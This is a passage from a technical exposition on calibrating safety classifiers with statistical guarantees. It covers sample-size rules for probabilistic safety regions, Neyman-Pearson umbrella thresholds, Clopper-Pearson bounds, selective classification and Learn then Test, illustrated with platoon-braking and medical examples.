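The formula goes back to work on randomised control design. Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, start from the inequality

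B(m; n, ε) ≤ aᵐ (1 - ε + ε/a)ⁿ for every a ≥ 1.

To obtain it, multiply the i-th term of the binomial sum by aᵐ⁻ⁱ, which is at least 1 as long as i is at most m. Then extend the sum from m to n, which adds only positive terms, and apply the binomial theorem. Each choice of a leads to a sufficient sample size. Setting a to Euler's number e, for example, shows that n ≥ (1.59/ε)(m + ln(1/δ)) is enough. They also prove a bound that is sharper for some settings:

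n ≥ (1/ε) [m + ln(1/δ) + √(2m ln(1/δ))].

Here m is the number of cases that may lie above the boundary, which is r - 1 in the classifier theorem.

Mammarella and colleagues let this number grow with the calibration set, up to half of the εn cases that one expects in the top share ε. Putting m = εn/2 into the bound gives

n ≥ n/2 + (1/ε) ln(1/δ) + √(n (1/ε) ln(1/δ)).

This is a quadratic inequality in √n. Its solution is n ≥ (1 + √3)² (1/ε) ln(1/δ), and (1 + √3)² is about 7.464. Rounding up gives the rule

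n ≥ (7.47/ε) ln(1/δ), with r = εn/2 rounded up to a whole number.

For δ = 10⁻⁶ the logarithm is 13.8, and the requirements are as follows:

| Risk level ε | Cases needed by the 7.47 rule (r = 52) | Cases needed with r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,320 | 1,375 |
| 0.05 | 2,064 | 270 |
| 0.1 | 1,032 | 132 |

In every row, r = 52 because the rule makes εn depend only on δ. Here εn is 103.2, and half of that, rounded up, is 52. Strictly, the rule requires one more case in each row, since 103.2018 divided by 0.01 is slightly over 10,320. The missing case does no harm because rounding 7.464 up to 7.47 has already added a few cases.

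The rule also requires more data than the theorem needs. With 10,320 cases and r = 52, the exact binomial sum is about 8 in a billion, over a hundred times smaller than the required one in a million. Solving the condition exactly for r = 52 reduces the requirement to about 9,350 cases. An engineer who already has 10,320 cases can instead raise r to 59 and get a slightly larger region. The exact calculation is worth the small effort when each calibration case requires a crash test or an hour of an expert's time.

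### What a larger discarding number buys

Using r = 1 gives the same guarantee as r = 52 with about an eighth of the data, but it usually makes the safety region much smaller than ε requires, which raises more false alarms. This happens because the single worst collision in the calibration set determines the boundary, so no known collision remains inside.

We can calculate how much stricter this is by ranking a new case with the n calibration cases by auxiliary score. Without ties at the boundary, the new case is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places, and r of those places are above the r-th largest calibration score. Averaged over calibration sets, the joint error rate of the region is therefore r/(n + 1). For r = 52 and 10,320 cases this is 0.50%, about half of the permitted 1%. For r = 1 and 1,375 cases it is 0.07%, about a fourteenth of the permitted rate.

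The two-dimensional demonstration by Carlevaro and colleagues lets us convert these rates into false alarms. Half of its cases are safe and half unsafe, drawn from two round Gaussian clouds centred at (-1, -1) and (1, 1), each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The best possible classifier for these data is a straight line, and for such a line we can calculate the share of safe cases that stay inside the region. The table does this for ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Its middle rows use a general version of the 7.47 rule in the 2023 paper, with r set to a tenth, a half and four fifths of εn, though any fraction is allowed.

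| r | Calibration cases | Average joint error rate | Safe cases kept at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,375 | 0.07% | 44% |
| 3 | 2,450 | 0.12% | 51% |
| 52 | 10,320 | 0.50% | 69% |
| 548 | 68,380 | 0.80% | 75% |
| Ideal boundary | - | 1% | 78% |

Raising r from 1 to 52 reduces the share of safe cases that trigger a false alarm from 56% to 31%. Raising it further to 548 takes almost seven times as much data and lowers the share by only another 6 percentage points. Using about half of the error budget, as the 7.47 rule does, is a reasonable compromise when calibration cases are easy to obtain.

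A larger r also makes the result more predictable. In nine out of ten calibration sets with r = 1, the region for this example would keep between 17% and 58% of the safe cases. With r = 52 the range is 66% to 72%, so two teams that calibrate the same classifier on separate data would get nearly the same boundary.

Labelling errors have a similar effect. If someone records a harmless event as a collision, the classifier may well give it a high boundary value. With r = 1, that one wrong label sets the boundary and could remove most of the region. With r = 52, up to 51 such cases can lie above the boundary, although each takes a place that a real missed hazard could have had. Recording a collision as harmless is more dangerous, because the collision drops out of the ranking and the region becomes too large, and no choice of r protects against that.

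The sizes that Carlevaro and colleagues report for their demonstration don't fit the 7.47 rule. They used between 146 calibration cases at ε = 0.5 and 7,261 at ε = 0.01, with δ at one in a million, and refer to the rule as the source of these figures. It would give 207 and 10,320. The exact binomial condition with one fixed r doesn't explain them either. Both figures do match the sharper bound of Alamo and colleagues with m = 30:

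30 + 13.8 + √(2 × 30 × 13.8) = 72.6,

which gives 7,261 when divided by 0.01 and 146 when divided by 0.5, after rounding up. This value of m corresponds to r = 31, for which the exact condition would require only about 6,480 and 111 cases.

The smaller sets are therefore sufficient if the researchers used r = 31. Someone who reproduces the example with 7,261 cases and the usual r, half of εn, would get r = 37 and a failure probability of about 1.4 in a million, slightly above the stated limit. The difference doesn't matter in practice for a demonstration, but it shows that readers need r as well as the calibration size to verify the guarantee.

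### When the calibration set holds too few unsafe cases

Returning the whole input space, as in the earlier example of a platoon with 2% collisions, is valid for the joint error rate because finding fewer than r unsafe cases is strong evidence that such cases are rare. With ε = 0.05 and 2,064 calibration cases, a collision rate above 5% would produce more than 103 collisions on average, and the chance of seeing 51 or fewer would be less than one in a million. The engineer can therefore conclude that at most 5% of all events end in a collision.

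The certificate in this case does not depend on the classifier. The calculation uses no boundary value, and a network with random weights would receive the same certificate as a carefully trained one.

The problem doesn't disappear as soon as the calibration set contains r unsafe cases. With exactly 52 collisions and r = 52, the lowest of their boundary values sets the boundary, and the other 51 collisions remain inside. In general the region keeps r - 1 of the unsafe calibration cases, however many there are, unless several are tied at the boundary. For 2,064 cases and r = 52, the share of known collisions that the calibrated classifier still labels safe depends on how common collisions are:

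| Collisions among all events | Collisions in the calibration set | Still labelled safe | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 41 | 41 | 100% |
| 3% | 62 | 51 | 82% |
| 5% | 103 | 51 | 50% |
| 10% | 206 | 51 | 25% |
| 25% | 516 | 51 | 10% |
| 50% | 1,032 | 51 | 5% |

Every row has the same certificate, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁶. An engineer should therefore report the number of unsafe calibration cases with the certificate. Dividing r - 1 by this number gives a rough estimate of the miss rate and requires no extra work, because the procedure has already counted the cases.

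Choosing r = 1 avoids the whole-space result in most cases but doesn't solve the underlying problem. In a platoon where 2% of events end in a collision, the 270 calibration cases for r = 1 would contain about five collisions, with only a 0.4% chance of containing none. If they contain any, the procedure would draw a real boundary that excludes them all, but the certificate would still be uninformative because ε exceeds the share of unsafe events. With ε lowered to 0.005, the 7.47 rule requires about 20,640 cases, including about 413 collisions. The region would still contain 51 of those collisions, or 12%.

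When calibration finds fewer than r unsafe cases, the theorem allows software to keep the classifier's original boundary or a stricter one instead of using the whole input space. This doesn't weaken the certificate, because if unsafe cases make up at most a share ε of all cases, every region has a joint error rate of at most ε. The software should also notify the engineer that ε is too large for the hazard, since the certificate doesn't show this.

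## Limiting missed hazards and counting the false alarms this costs

A calibrated boundary limits missed hazards but not false alarms. Raising ρ removes safe cases from the safety region along with unsafe ones. How many safe cases it removes depends on how much the classifier's scores for the two classes overlap.

### What each avoided hazard costs

Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, use an example in which the overlap is known exactly. In the terms used here, the boundary values of unsafe cases follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0, those of safe cases follow one with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The classifier labels a case safe when its boundary value exceeds ρ, so

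miss rate = 1 - Φ(ρ)

false alarm rate = Φ(ρ - 2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable lies below z. The false alarm rate is the share of safe cases that the classifier labels unsafe.

| ρ | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Extra false alarms per further hazard caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.3% | 0.14 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 1 |
| 1.28 | 10% | 23.6% | 1.8 |
| 1.64 | 5% | 36.1% | 3.6 |
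| 2.33 | 1% | 62.8% | 14 |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 86.2% | 65 |

The last column gives the number of false alarms added for each further hazard caught, assuming equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases. It equals the ratio of the heights of the two bell curves at the boundary, exp(2ρ - 2), so it grows exponentially with ρ. At ρ = 1 the classifier makes the fewest errors overall, and moving the boundary slightly trades missed hazards for false alarms one for one. At a miss rate of 1%, catching one more hazard adds 14 false alarms.

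Lowering the miss rate adds more false alarms per additional hazard caught when hazards are rare. If 500 of 10,000 braking events end in a collision, lowering the miss rate from 5% to 1% catches 20 more collisions and adds about 2,530 false alarms.

In this example, no other region with the same miss rate keeps more safe cases. Suppose the miss rate has a fixed limit. Including an input x in the region adds to the miss rate in proportion to the density f(x | unsafe) and keeps safe cases in proportion to f(x | safe). The best region therefore includes the inputs with the highest ratio f(x | safe) / f(x | unsafe) until the miss rate reaches its limit. This is the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 for statistical tests. In the example the ratio is exp(2x - 2), which rises with x, so a single threshold on x is optimal. With real data nobody knows the two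 densities, and a trained score only approximates the order that their ratio would give.

### Neyman-Pearson classification

Neyman-Pearson classification applies this idea to trained classifiers. The user limits the error rate on one class, called the protected class, to at most α and looks for the classifier with the lowest error rate on the other. Here the protected class is the unsafe one, so the aim is the lowest false alarm rate among classifiers with a miss rate of at most α. Papers in this field call the protected class "class 0" and its error "type I".

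Tong and colleagues tested the obvious way to set the threshold, which is to move it until 5% of the known unsafe cases lie on the safe side. In 1,000 simulated data sets from the two-Gaussian example, each with about 500 unsafe cases, only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true miss rate below 5%, because sampling error is about equally likely to make the threshold too strict or too lenient. Cross-validation, which averages the observed error over several subsets of the data, did no better.

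Earlier theory could guarantee the limit, but at a high price. *Tightening Control in Neyman--Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) describes the resulting bounds as often too conservative for practical use. The umbrella algorithm of Tong and colleagues avoids them by calculating the exact probability of failure. It works with any classifier that produces a score, hence its name:

1. Split the unsafe cases at random into two halves.
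2. Train the classifier on one half together with all the safe cases.
3. Compute the boundary values of the n unsafe cases in the other half and sort them from lowest to highest.
4. Use the k-th lowest as the threshold, where k is the smallest rank with v(k) ≤ δ.

The function v(k) is the violation rate, the largest possible chance that the classifier's true miss rate exceeds α:

v(k) = Σ (n choose j) (1 - α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = k, ..., n.

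As in the proof for safety regions, the formula comes from counting cases on one side of a fixed point. Here, that point is the value exceeded by a share α of all unsafe cases. The miss rate is too high only if at least k of the n held-out values fall below this point, and each value falls below it with probability at most 1 - α.

The strictest choice is k = n, which puts the threshold at the highest held-out value. Then v(n) = (1 - α)ⁿ, and if even this exceeds δ, no held-out value will serve as a threshold. The algorithm therefore needs

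n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 - α)

held-out unsafe cases. For a 5% miss rate at 95% confidence, that is 59. A 10% miss rate at 95% confidence takes 29 cases, and a 5% miss rate at 90% confidence takes 45. Tong and colleagues print these last two figures the wrong way round.

A threshold set with the minimum of 59 cases is valid but raises many false alarms. Its average miss rate is 1/60, or 1.7%, below the permitted 5%. In the two-Gaussian example, a classifier with that miss rate raises false alarms on 55% of safe cases, compared with 36% at a miss rate of exactly 5%. With 250 held-out cases, six are allowed to lie above the threshold, and the false alarm rate at the average miss rate falls to 47%. With 1,000 cases, it is about 41%.

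A larger simulation by Tong and colleagues agrees closely with the formula. They trained six kinds of classifier on 1,000 data sets from each of two models, again with about 250 unsafe cases held out. The formula predicts an average miss rate of 7/251, or 2.8%, and a violation rate of 3.1%. The measured average miss rates were all between 2.78% and 2.82%, and the violation rates were between 2.0% and 3.6%.

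The results depend partly on how the data are randomly split, so the algorithm can repeat the split and combine the resulting classifiers by vote. With 15 splits, the violation rates fell to 0.5% or less and false alarm rates varied less between data sets, but the proof covers only a single split.

When unsafe cases are very scarce, there may be fewer than the 59 required. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2020) describes a lung cancer data set in which only 31 of 181 patients have the rarer type. It proposes a threshold that has no minimum sample size but assumes that both classes are Gaussian with the same spread. That assumption matters most in the tail of the distribution, where 31 patients provide almost no evidence to check it.

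### The same ranking, counted over different cases

The umbrella algorithm and the rule for probabilistic safety regions look different on paper, but they use the same binomial sum. If the threshold is the k-th lowest of n values, it is also the r-th highest, with r = n - k + 1. At least k values lie below a given point exactly when at most r - 1 do not, so

v(k) = B(r - 1; n, α).

This is the condition that Carlevaro and colleagues impose, with α in place of ε. The difference lies in which cases n counts:

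| | Umbrella algorithm | Probabilistic safety region |
|---|---|---|
| Cases counted in n | Held-out unsafe cases | All calibration cases, safe and unsafe |
| Boundary | r-th highest boundary value among unsafe cases | r-th highest boundary value among unsafe cases |
| Condition on r | B(r - 1; n, α) ≤ δ | B(r - 1; n, ε) ≤ δ |
| Bounded rate | Miss rate | Joint error rate |
| Too few unsafe cases | No valid threshold | Whole input space |
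| Unsafe cases become more common | Bound still holds if they look the same | Bound may fail |

Suppose 2,064 calibration events contain 1,032 collisions, and δ is one in a million. With ε = 0.05, the safety-region rule picks the 52nd highest boundary value among the collisions. The umbrella algorithm can use the same value for α = 0.1. The two certificates agree because a miss rate of 10% is a joint error rate of 5% when half of all events are unsafe.

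The two certificates differ more when collisions are rarer. If only 206 of the 2,064 events are collisions, the safety-region rule still leaves 51 of them inside the region. To certify a miss rate of 10%, the umbrella algorithm must set its threshold at the fourth-highest collision score, which leaves three inside. It can't certify 5% at this δ, because that takes at least 270 collisions. For someone who needs to limit the miss rate, getting no certificate is more useful than getting one for the whole input space.

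Counting only unsafe cases also relaxes the requirements on the data. The engineer may decide in advance how many collisions to simulate, and the share of collisions in the calibration set need not match their share on the road. The simulated collisions must still be independent, correctly labeled and typical of those the classifier will face. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) notes that harmless events recorded as collisions tend to make the threshold too strict.

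### Reading the cost from a curve

An engineer who has not fixed α may first want to see how many false alarms each limit would cause. The usual tool is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which for a safety region plots the share of safe cases kept against the miss rate at every threshold. Both rates are estimated from a sample. When Tong and colleagues used such curves to choose thresholds for a target miss rate of 5%, about 30% of the resulting classifiers exceeded it.

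Their alternative, the NP-ROC band, plots a guaranteed limit on the miss rate along the horizontal axis. For each rank k, they find the smallest limit α with v(k) ≤ δ. They also hold out half of the safe cases and use the number above the threshold to calculate lower and upper bounds on the share kept, so each limit comes with a range for the false alarms it causes. The limit fails with probability at most δ, and the range with probability at most 2δ.

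With few examples of a hazard, the umbrella algorithm can't certify a low miss rate. In data on mass killings by governments, only 60 of 6,365 observations came just before a mass killing began. With half of those 60 held out, the lowest miss rate the algorithm can certify at 90% confidence is 7.4%. Based on the band for a random forest, Tong and colleagues suggest a miss-rate limit of 20% for analysts who can accept false alarms on up to 40% of the other observations.

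They recommend choosing α in this way, but the guarantee holds separately for each rank fixed in advance. An engineer who picks a point after scanning the band has used the calibration data to make the choice, so the stated δ no longer applies. To keep the guarantee valid, the engineer can draw the band from one data set and calibrate on another, or divide δ by the number of limits considered.

### A better score

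Calibration can't improve a poor score, so most of the possible reduction in false alarms comes from training. If the two bell curves in the example were three standard deviations apart instead of two, the false alarm rate would drop from 36% to 9% at a 5% miss rate, and from 63% to 25% at a 1% miss rate.

In the larger simulation, all six classifiers had the same guarantee but very different false-alarm rates. On data from two Gaussian clouds, logistic regression raised false alarms on 19% of safe cases, AdaBoost on 24%, a random forest on 26% and a support vector machine on 34%. The best possible classifier would have raised them on 11.8% of safe cases at a miss rate of exactly 5%, and on 18% at the 2.8% miss rate that calibration produced. Better training could therefore hardly have improved logistic regression, but it could have roughly halved the support vector machine's false alarms.

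Performance at the default threshold is a poor guide to performance at a strict one. Tong and colleagues also trained classifiers on gene measurements from 498 children's tumours, 176 of them high-risk, with α = δ = 0.1. The table gives average error rates on test data, where a miss is a high-risk tumour that the classifier labels as lower-risk:

| Classifier | Default: misses | Default: false alarms | Calibrated: misses | Calibrated: false alarms |
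|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised logistic regression | 9.4% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| Random forest | 12.5% | 5.7% | 5.1% | 12.9% |
| Naive Bayes | 10.6% | 14.4% | 1.9% | 76.3% |

Naive Bayes looks tolerable before calibration but is useless afterwards, because it gives many high-risk tumours scores far into the safe range. In the same experiment, calibrating a random forest's threshold on its training data led it to miss 53% of high-risk tumours, although the target was 10%.

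The ranking of two classifiers can reverse as α changes. In another simulation, one input separated the classes moderately well throughout. On a second input, safe cases were spread much more widely, so more of them lay far from the unsafe ones. The classifier using the second input kept more safe cases at miss rates below about 16%, while the one using the first kept more at higher rates. Engineers should therefore compare classifiers at the limit they intend to certify.

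### What class weights can do

When misses are harmful, developers often penalise them more during training, as Carlevaro and colleagues do with τ, the weight on errors in unsafe cases.

Weights alone guarantee nothing. A classifier that minimises the weighted error labels an input safe when

f(x | safe) / f(x | unsafe) > [τ / (1 - τ)] × [Pr{y = -1} / Pr{y = +1}].

In the two-Gaussian example with τ = 0.9 and equally common classes, this puts the boundary at 2.1, and the miss rate is 1.8%. If only 10% of cases are unsafe, the same τ puts the boundary at 1, and the miss rate is 15.9%. The weight sets how many false alarms count as much as one missed hazard, and the miss rate then depends on how common hazards are. Tong, Xia and colleagues add that people may disagree about how to weigh the two errors, or find it morally unacceptable to weigh them at all, as in medical diagnosis. A limit on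 the miss rate can be set without choosing such a weight.

When calibration follows training, the weights may have no effect. In this example, τ only moves the boundary along a fixed order of cases, and calibration then moves it to the same final position regardless of τ. Weights can help when they change the order. A sphere in SVDD can't follow every contour of the data, so with a high τ, training produces a sphere that avoids dense groups of unsafe cases, even if it leaves out more safe ones. It is hard to predict whether this enlarges the calibrated region, so researchers try several values of τ.

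### Choosing among several candidates

Someone who tries several values and keeps the best may be selecting for luck. Carlevaro and colleagues correct δ to account for this. They fix a finite list of m candidate classifiers in advance, calibrate each on the same data with the same r, and keep the one whose region contains the most safe calibration cases, which is the one with the lowest observed false alarm rate. They can use the safe cases to choose because the boundary is set without using those cases' boundary values.

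The correction follows from Bonferroni's inequality, which states that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their chances. For each candidate, the chance that its region breaks the bound is at most B(r - 1; n, ε). The chance that any of the m regions does so is therefore at most

m × B(r - 1; n, ε).

If this is at most δ, then with confidence 1 - δ all m regions are valid at once, and the engineer can pick one by any criterion. In the sample-size rule δ becomes δ/m:

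n ≥ (7.47/ε) ln(m/δ).

Carlevaro and colleagues demonstrated the choice on the two Gaussian clouds used earlier, with 10% outliers added to each class. They tested 27 candidates, combining nine values of τ with three values of η, which controls how closely SVDD fits the training data. The region that kept the most safe cases had τ = 0.9 and η = 0.1. With ε = 0.05 and δ at one in a million, the rule requires about 2,064 cases for a single classifier and about 2,557 for 27, an increase of 24%.

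The demonstration used 2,064 cases, the number calculated without the correction. The guarantee still holds because the 7.47 rule requires more data than the theorem does. With r = 52, the exact binomial sum multiplied by 27 is about 1.3 in ten million. The same calibration set would be large enough for about 200 candidates.

Because m appears inside a logarithm, a longer list requires little extra data. At this δ, a million candidates would only double the size of the calibration set. However, the list must include everything the engineer tried, including alternative values of r and any settings dropped after seeing the calibration results.

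Another option is to choose the candidate on separate validation data and then calibrate only that one. This needs no correction, and the validation data need not meet stricter standards than the training data. It makes sense when calibration cases are expensive and older or simulated data are plentiful.

The share of safe cases that the winning region keeps also tends to look slightly too high, because it is the best of 27 observed shares. If a region truly keeps 70% of safe cases, and the calibration set contains 1,032 of them, the observed share has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. This bias doesn't affect the bound on missed hazards, but a fair estimate of the false alarm rate requires fresh test cases.

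### When no boundary satisfies both limits

Sometimes the user also needs a limit on false alarms, and no single threshold meets both limits. In the two-Gaussian example, no classifier that must label every case can hold both error rates to 5%. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) lets the classifier leave uncertain cases undecided. The method uses two thresholds and labels the cases beyond them safe or unsafe. Among labeled cases, it limits the error rate in each true class.

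For the example, the best thresholds are about 0.09 and 1.91. The classifier labels a case unsafe below the lower threshold and safe above the upper one, and 5% of the decisions in each class are wrong. It leaves 43% of all cases undecided, so the surrounding system must have a sensible way to handle them.

Searching over pairs of thresholds would normally require a correction for the number of pairs. Rava and Gang avoid it by tying all the pairs to a single martingale (a type of random process) for each class and calculating exactly the chance that it ever crosses a critical level. The older Learn then Test framework can also avoid the correction by testing candidates one after another, but the order must be fixed beforehand and the search ends at the first failure. Rava and Gang report that their method decided substantially more cases than both versions of Learn then Test they tried, in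 one of their simulated settings and in two applications, recidivism and credit default. But their method searches thresholds for one trained score, so it doesn't remove the factor m when the candidates are 27 different classifiers.

### More than two levels of severity

Hazards often vary in severity, as with a severe collision, a minor collision and no collision. Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced hierarchical Neyman-Pearson classification, which limits under-classification, where a case is assigned to a less serious class than its true one. *HNPclassifier* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) implements the method in R.

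The classifier applies a series of tests. The first compares a score for the most serious class with a threshold t₁. If the score reaches t₁, the case goes into that class; otherwise, the next test compares a second score with t₂, and so on. The umbrella algorithm sets t₁. Setting t₂ in the same way would be too strict, since the first test has already put some second-class cases into the most serious class, where they can't count as under-classified.

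The software therefore relaxes the second limit. Suppose 600 of 1,000 held-out second-class cases get past the first test. To allow for sampling error, the software adds a margin of, say, 0.05 to this share, making it 0.65. A limit of 10% on all second-class cases then becomes 0.1/0.65, or 15.4%, on those that get past. The margin is too small with probability at most exp(-2 × 1,000 × 0.05²) = 0.7%, so the software reduces a δ of 10% to 9.3%. A looser t₁ can reduce errors in one class and add them in another, so the software searches over permitted combinations of thresholds for the one with the fewest remaining errors.

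Each class has its own δ. If two limits each use δ = 0.1, the guarantee that both hold has a confidence of only 80%.

In one simulation by Yang and colleagues, with three equally common classes, the overall error rate rose only from 22.3% to 22.9%. The increase was much larger in a survey of 253,680 Americans, where they ranked pre-diabetes first, diabetes second and good health last. Ordinary logistic regression under-classified every person with pre-diabetes and 82% of those with diabetes, but its overall error rate was only 15.4% because 84% of the respondents were healthy. The hierarchical version cut the under-classification rates to 36% and 16%, within the limits of 40% and 20%, but raised the overall error rate to 45%. With a support vector machine, the overall error rate reached 78%.

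### Complex inputs and small samples

The umbrella algorithm needs only a score, so it also works for inputs with a complicated structure. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies it to tensors, which are arrays of numbers with several dimensions, such as a stack of images. The scores come from a linear method and a neural network, both designed to preserve the tensor structure. In simulations with 15 × 15 × 15 arrays and a 5% limit, the uncalibrated classifiers exceeded the limit in every run, while the calibrated ones exceeded it in 1.4% to 9.6% of runs, within the permitted 10%.

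In their tests on real molecules, limiting misses led to many more false alarms when data were scarce. One set contains 188 compounds, of which 125 strongly cause mutations. The uncalibrated neural network missed 9.9% of these on average and raised false alarms on 19% of the others. With a 5% limit on misses, the false alarm rate rose to 71%, even though Liu and colleagues set δ to 0.5, which allows the limit to fail half the time. In a second set, they aimed to miss at most 1% of 365 active compounds. Even with half of these held out, the minimum-sample formula allows no δ below 16%. The false alarm rate rose from 78% to about 95%, so the classifier could rule out very few compounds.

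The formula for k in the paper's main text swaps α and 1 - α. Implementing it as printed would put the threshold near the wrong end of the ranking and let most harmful compounds pass as safe. The formula for v(k) given earlier is correct.

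## Bounding the error rate inside a chosen region

An engineer can bound the in-region error rate, the share of cases labelled safe that are really unsafe, by fixing the region in advance and then counting cases. A limit on the miss rate doesn't bound this error rate.

### Counting cases in a region named in advance

Suppose a platoon operator wants a certificate for night driving in rain. The region consists of the night-time, rainy inputs that the calibrated classifier labels safe. The operator collects fresh braking events, keeps the m that fall in this region, and counts the k that end in a collision.

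Each event in the region is unsafe with probability equal to the in-region error rate, so k follows a binomial distribution with m trials. The operator can't control m exactly, but the bound holds for every value of m and therefore also when m is random, as the proof in *SIFT* (2026) shows for a similar problem.

The Clopper-Pearson upper bound U is the error rate at which finding k or fewer unsafe cases would have probability δ:

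B(k; m, U) = δ.

The true rate exceeds U with probability at most δ. Software can compute U directly as the (1 - δ) quantile of a Beta(k + 1, m - k) distribution. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers that may decline to answer, uses this form.

When k is zero, the equation becomes (1 - U)ᵐ = δ. With 299 cases and no collisions, U is 1% at 95% confidence. A single collision among the 299 raises U to 1.6%. Certifying 1% takes 473 cases if one is unsafe, 628 if two are, and 773 if three are. As in calibration, the operator must choose the amount of data beforehand.

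Only cases inside the region count. If 2% of braking events happen at night in rain and the classifier labels 60% of those safe, it takes about 24,900 braking events from ordinary driving to get 299 that count. The operator may instead send vehicles out on rainy nights, as long as those nights are typical of the ones the certificate will cover.

Certifying several regions at once takes more cases in each. For ten certificates to hold with 95% joint confidence, Bonferroni's inequality gives δ = 0.005 for each, which raises the number of collision-free cases per region from 299 to 528. With only 299 in each, the bounds would be 1.8% instead of 1%. The regions may overlap, and one case may count in several.

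### Choosing the region from the data

Often the engineer doesn't know beforehand which region will be safe enough and uses the data to find one. Suppose twenty separate regions, defined by weather and speed, each contain 299 cases labelled safe, and the true error rate is slightly above 1% in every region. Each region has a 5% chance of showing no unsafe cases, so the chance that at least one region shows none is 64%. If the engineer picks such a region and computes the bound from the same 299 cases, the resulting 1% certificate is false. A valid bound requires either new cases from the chosen region or a correction for choosing among all twenty.

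When the candidates are nested, as they are for different values of ρ, testing them in a fixed order avoids the correction. The engineer lists the values of ρ in advance, starts with the strictest, tests each at the full δ and stops at the first failure. The table shows an invented example with a limit of 1% and δ = 0.05. The p-value is B(k; m, 0.01), the chance of finding k or fewer unsafe cases if the in-region error rate were 1%. It is at most δ exactly when the Clopper-Pearson bound is at most 1%.

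| ρ | Cases labelled safe | Unsafe among them | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 400 | 0 | 1.8% | Certified |
| 0.8 | 700 | 2 | 2.9% | Certified |
| 0.6 | 1,000 | 4 | 2.9% | Certified |
| 0.4 | 1,300 | 8 | 9.9% | Failed, stop |
| 0.2 | 1,800 | 9 | 1.5% | Not tested |

The engineer can use ρ = 0.6. No correction for the number of candidates is necessary. The procedure can't certify any region whose true error rate exceeds 1% without certifying the first such region in the list, and the chance of that is at most 5%, however long the list is. Bonferroni's correction for five candidates would require p-values of at most 1%, and none of these candidates would pass.

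The stopping rule excludes the region at ρ = 0.2, which would have passed if tested alone. A region with fewer than 299 cases fails even if all of them are safe, so the search ends immediately if the first region on the list is defined so strictly that it has fewer cases than that.

### Selective classification

The same problem arises for classifiers that may answer "don't know". In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) take a trained network with a confidence score and look for the lowest confidence threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted cases below a target. They call this error rate the selective risk, and they call the share of cases accepted the coverage. If accepting a case means labelling it safe, the selective risk is the in-region error rate.

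Their algorithm is a binary search:

1. Sort the n calibration cases by confidence.
2. Use the confidence of the middle case as a trial threshold, and count the accepted cases and the errors among them.
3. Compute the Clopper-Pearson bound from these counts with δ/k in place of δ, where k is log₂ n rounded up.
4. If the bound is below the target, try a lower threshold next, halfway through the remaining range. Otherwise try a higher one.
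5. After k trials, return the last threshold and its bound.

The last bound may exceed the target, so users have to check it. Geifman and El-Yaniv note that it can be far from the target when the confidence score ranks cases badly.

They tested the algorithm on standard image collections with δ = 0.001. On CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object, their network was wrong on about 6.5% of images when it had to answer every time. With a target error rate of 1%, it answered 79% of the test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred kinds, it answered only 21% of the images with a target of 2%. The test error stayed below the returned bound in all 38 combinations of network, task and target that they report.

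However, their proof has a gap. It assumes each threshold was fixed before the data arrived, but the search picks thresholds using the error counts from earlier trials. Dividing δ by k corrects for the k thresholds the search tested, but not for the others it might have tested with different data.

For thresholds listed in advance, dividing by k is enough if the true error rate never rises as the threshold tightens. Before its first wrong certificate, the search must then have accepted every good threshold it met and rejected every bad one. This fixes its path, so the first wrong certificate can occur at no more than k points. However, the condition may fail, because the error rate inside a region can rise as the region shrinks.

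*False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) uses a more cautious correction that divides δ by the total number of candidate thresholds. With 5,000 candidates, δ = 0.001 and a 1% target, this raises the minimum number of error-free accepted cases from 943 to 1,535. The original search is still in use, for example in *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which applies it to identifying molecules from mass spectra.

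### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, turned the idea of testing candidates into a general recipe:

1. List a finite number of settings for the trained model before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each setting, state the hypothesis that its error rate exceeds the limit.
3. Compute a p-value for each hypothesis from the calibration data.
4. Apply a rule that keeps the chance of even one false certificate at or below δ, such as Bonferroni's correction or testing in a fixed order.
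5. Use any certified setting, chosen by any criterion.

As with a finite list of candidate classifiers, the last step may use the same calibration data again.

Related earlier methods required the error rate to move in only one direction as the setting changes. Learn then Test does not, so it suits the in-region error rate. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the exact binomial p-value from the table above for that rate, and a more general inequality for errors measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

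The recipe also handles two limits at once, such as an in-region error rate of at most 1% and a miss rate of at most 10%. Each value of ρ gets a p-value for each limit, and the larger of the two becomes its combined p-value. The engineer does not need to split δ between the limits, because a value of ρ that breaks either one can pass only if the p-value for the broken limit is misleadingly small, which happens with probability at most δ.

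An engineer who doesn't know where to start the fixed order can start at several points in the list and divide δ by the number of starting points. In experiments by Angelopoulos and colleagues, fixed-order testing certified considerably more useful settings than Bonferroni's correction.

Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, compared rules for setting the confidence threshold above which software would act on a model's answer alone. The models chose among options described in text. In 190 evaluations with calibration and test data from the same source, thresholds chosen by observed accuracy failed to meet the promised accuracy in 147, while those chosen by Learn then Test met it in all 190. On two sets of about 3,000 external items, however, the rules with a statistical bound, including Learn then Test, failed to meet it in two of six cases.

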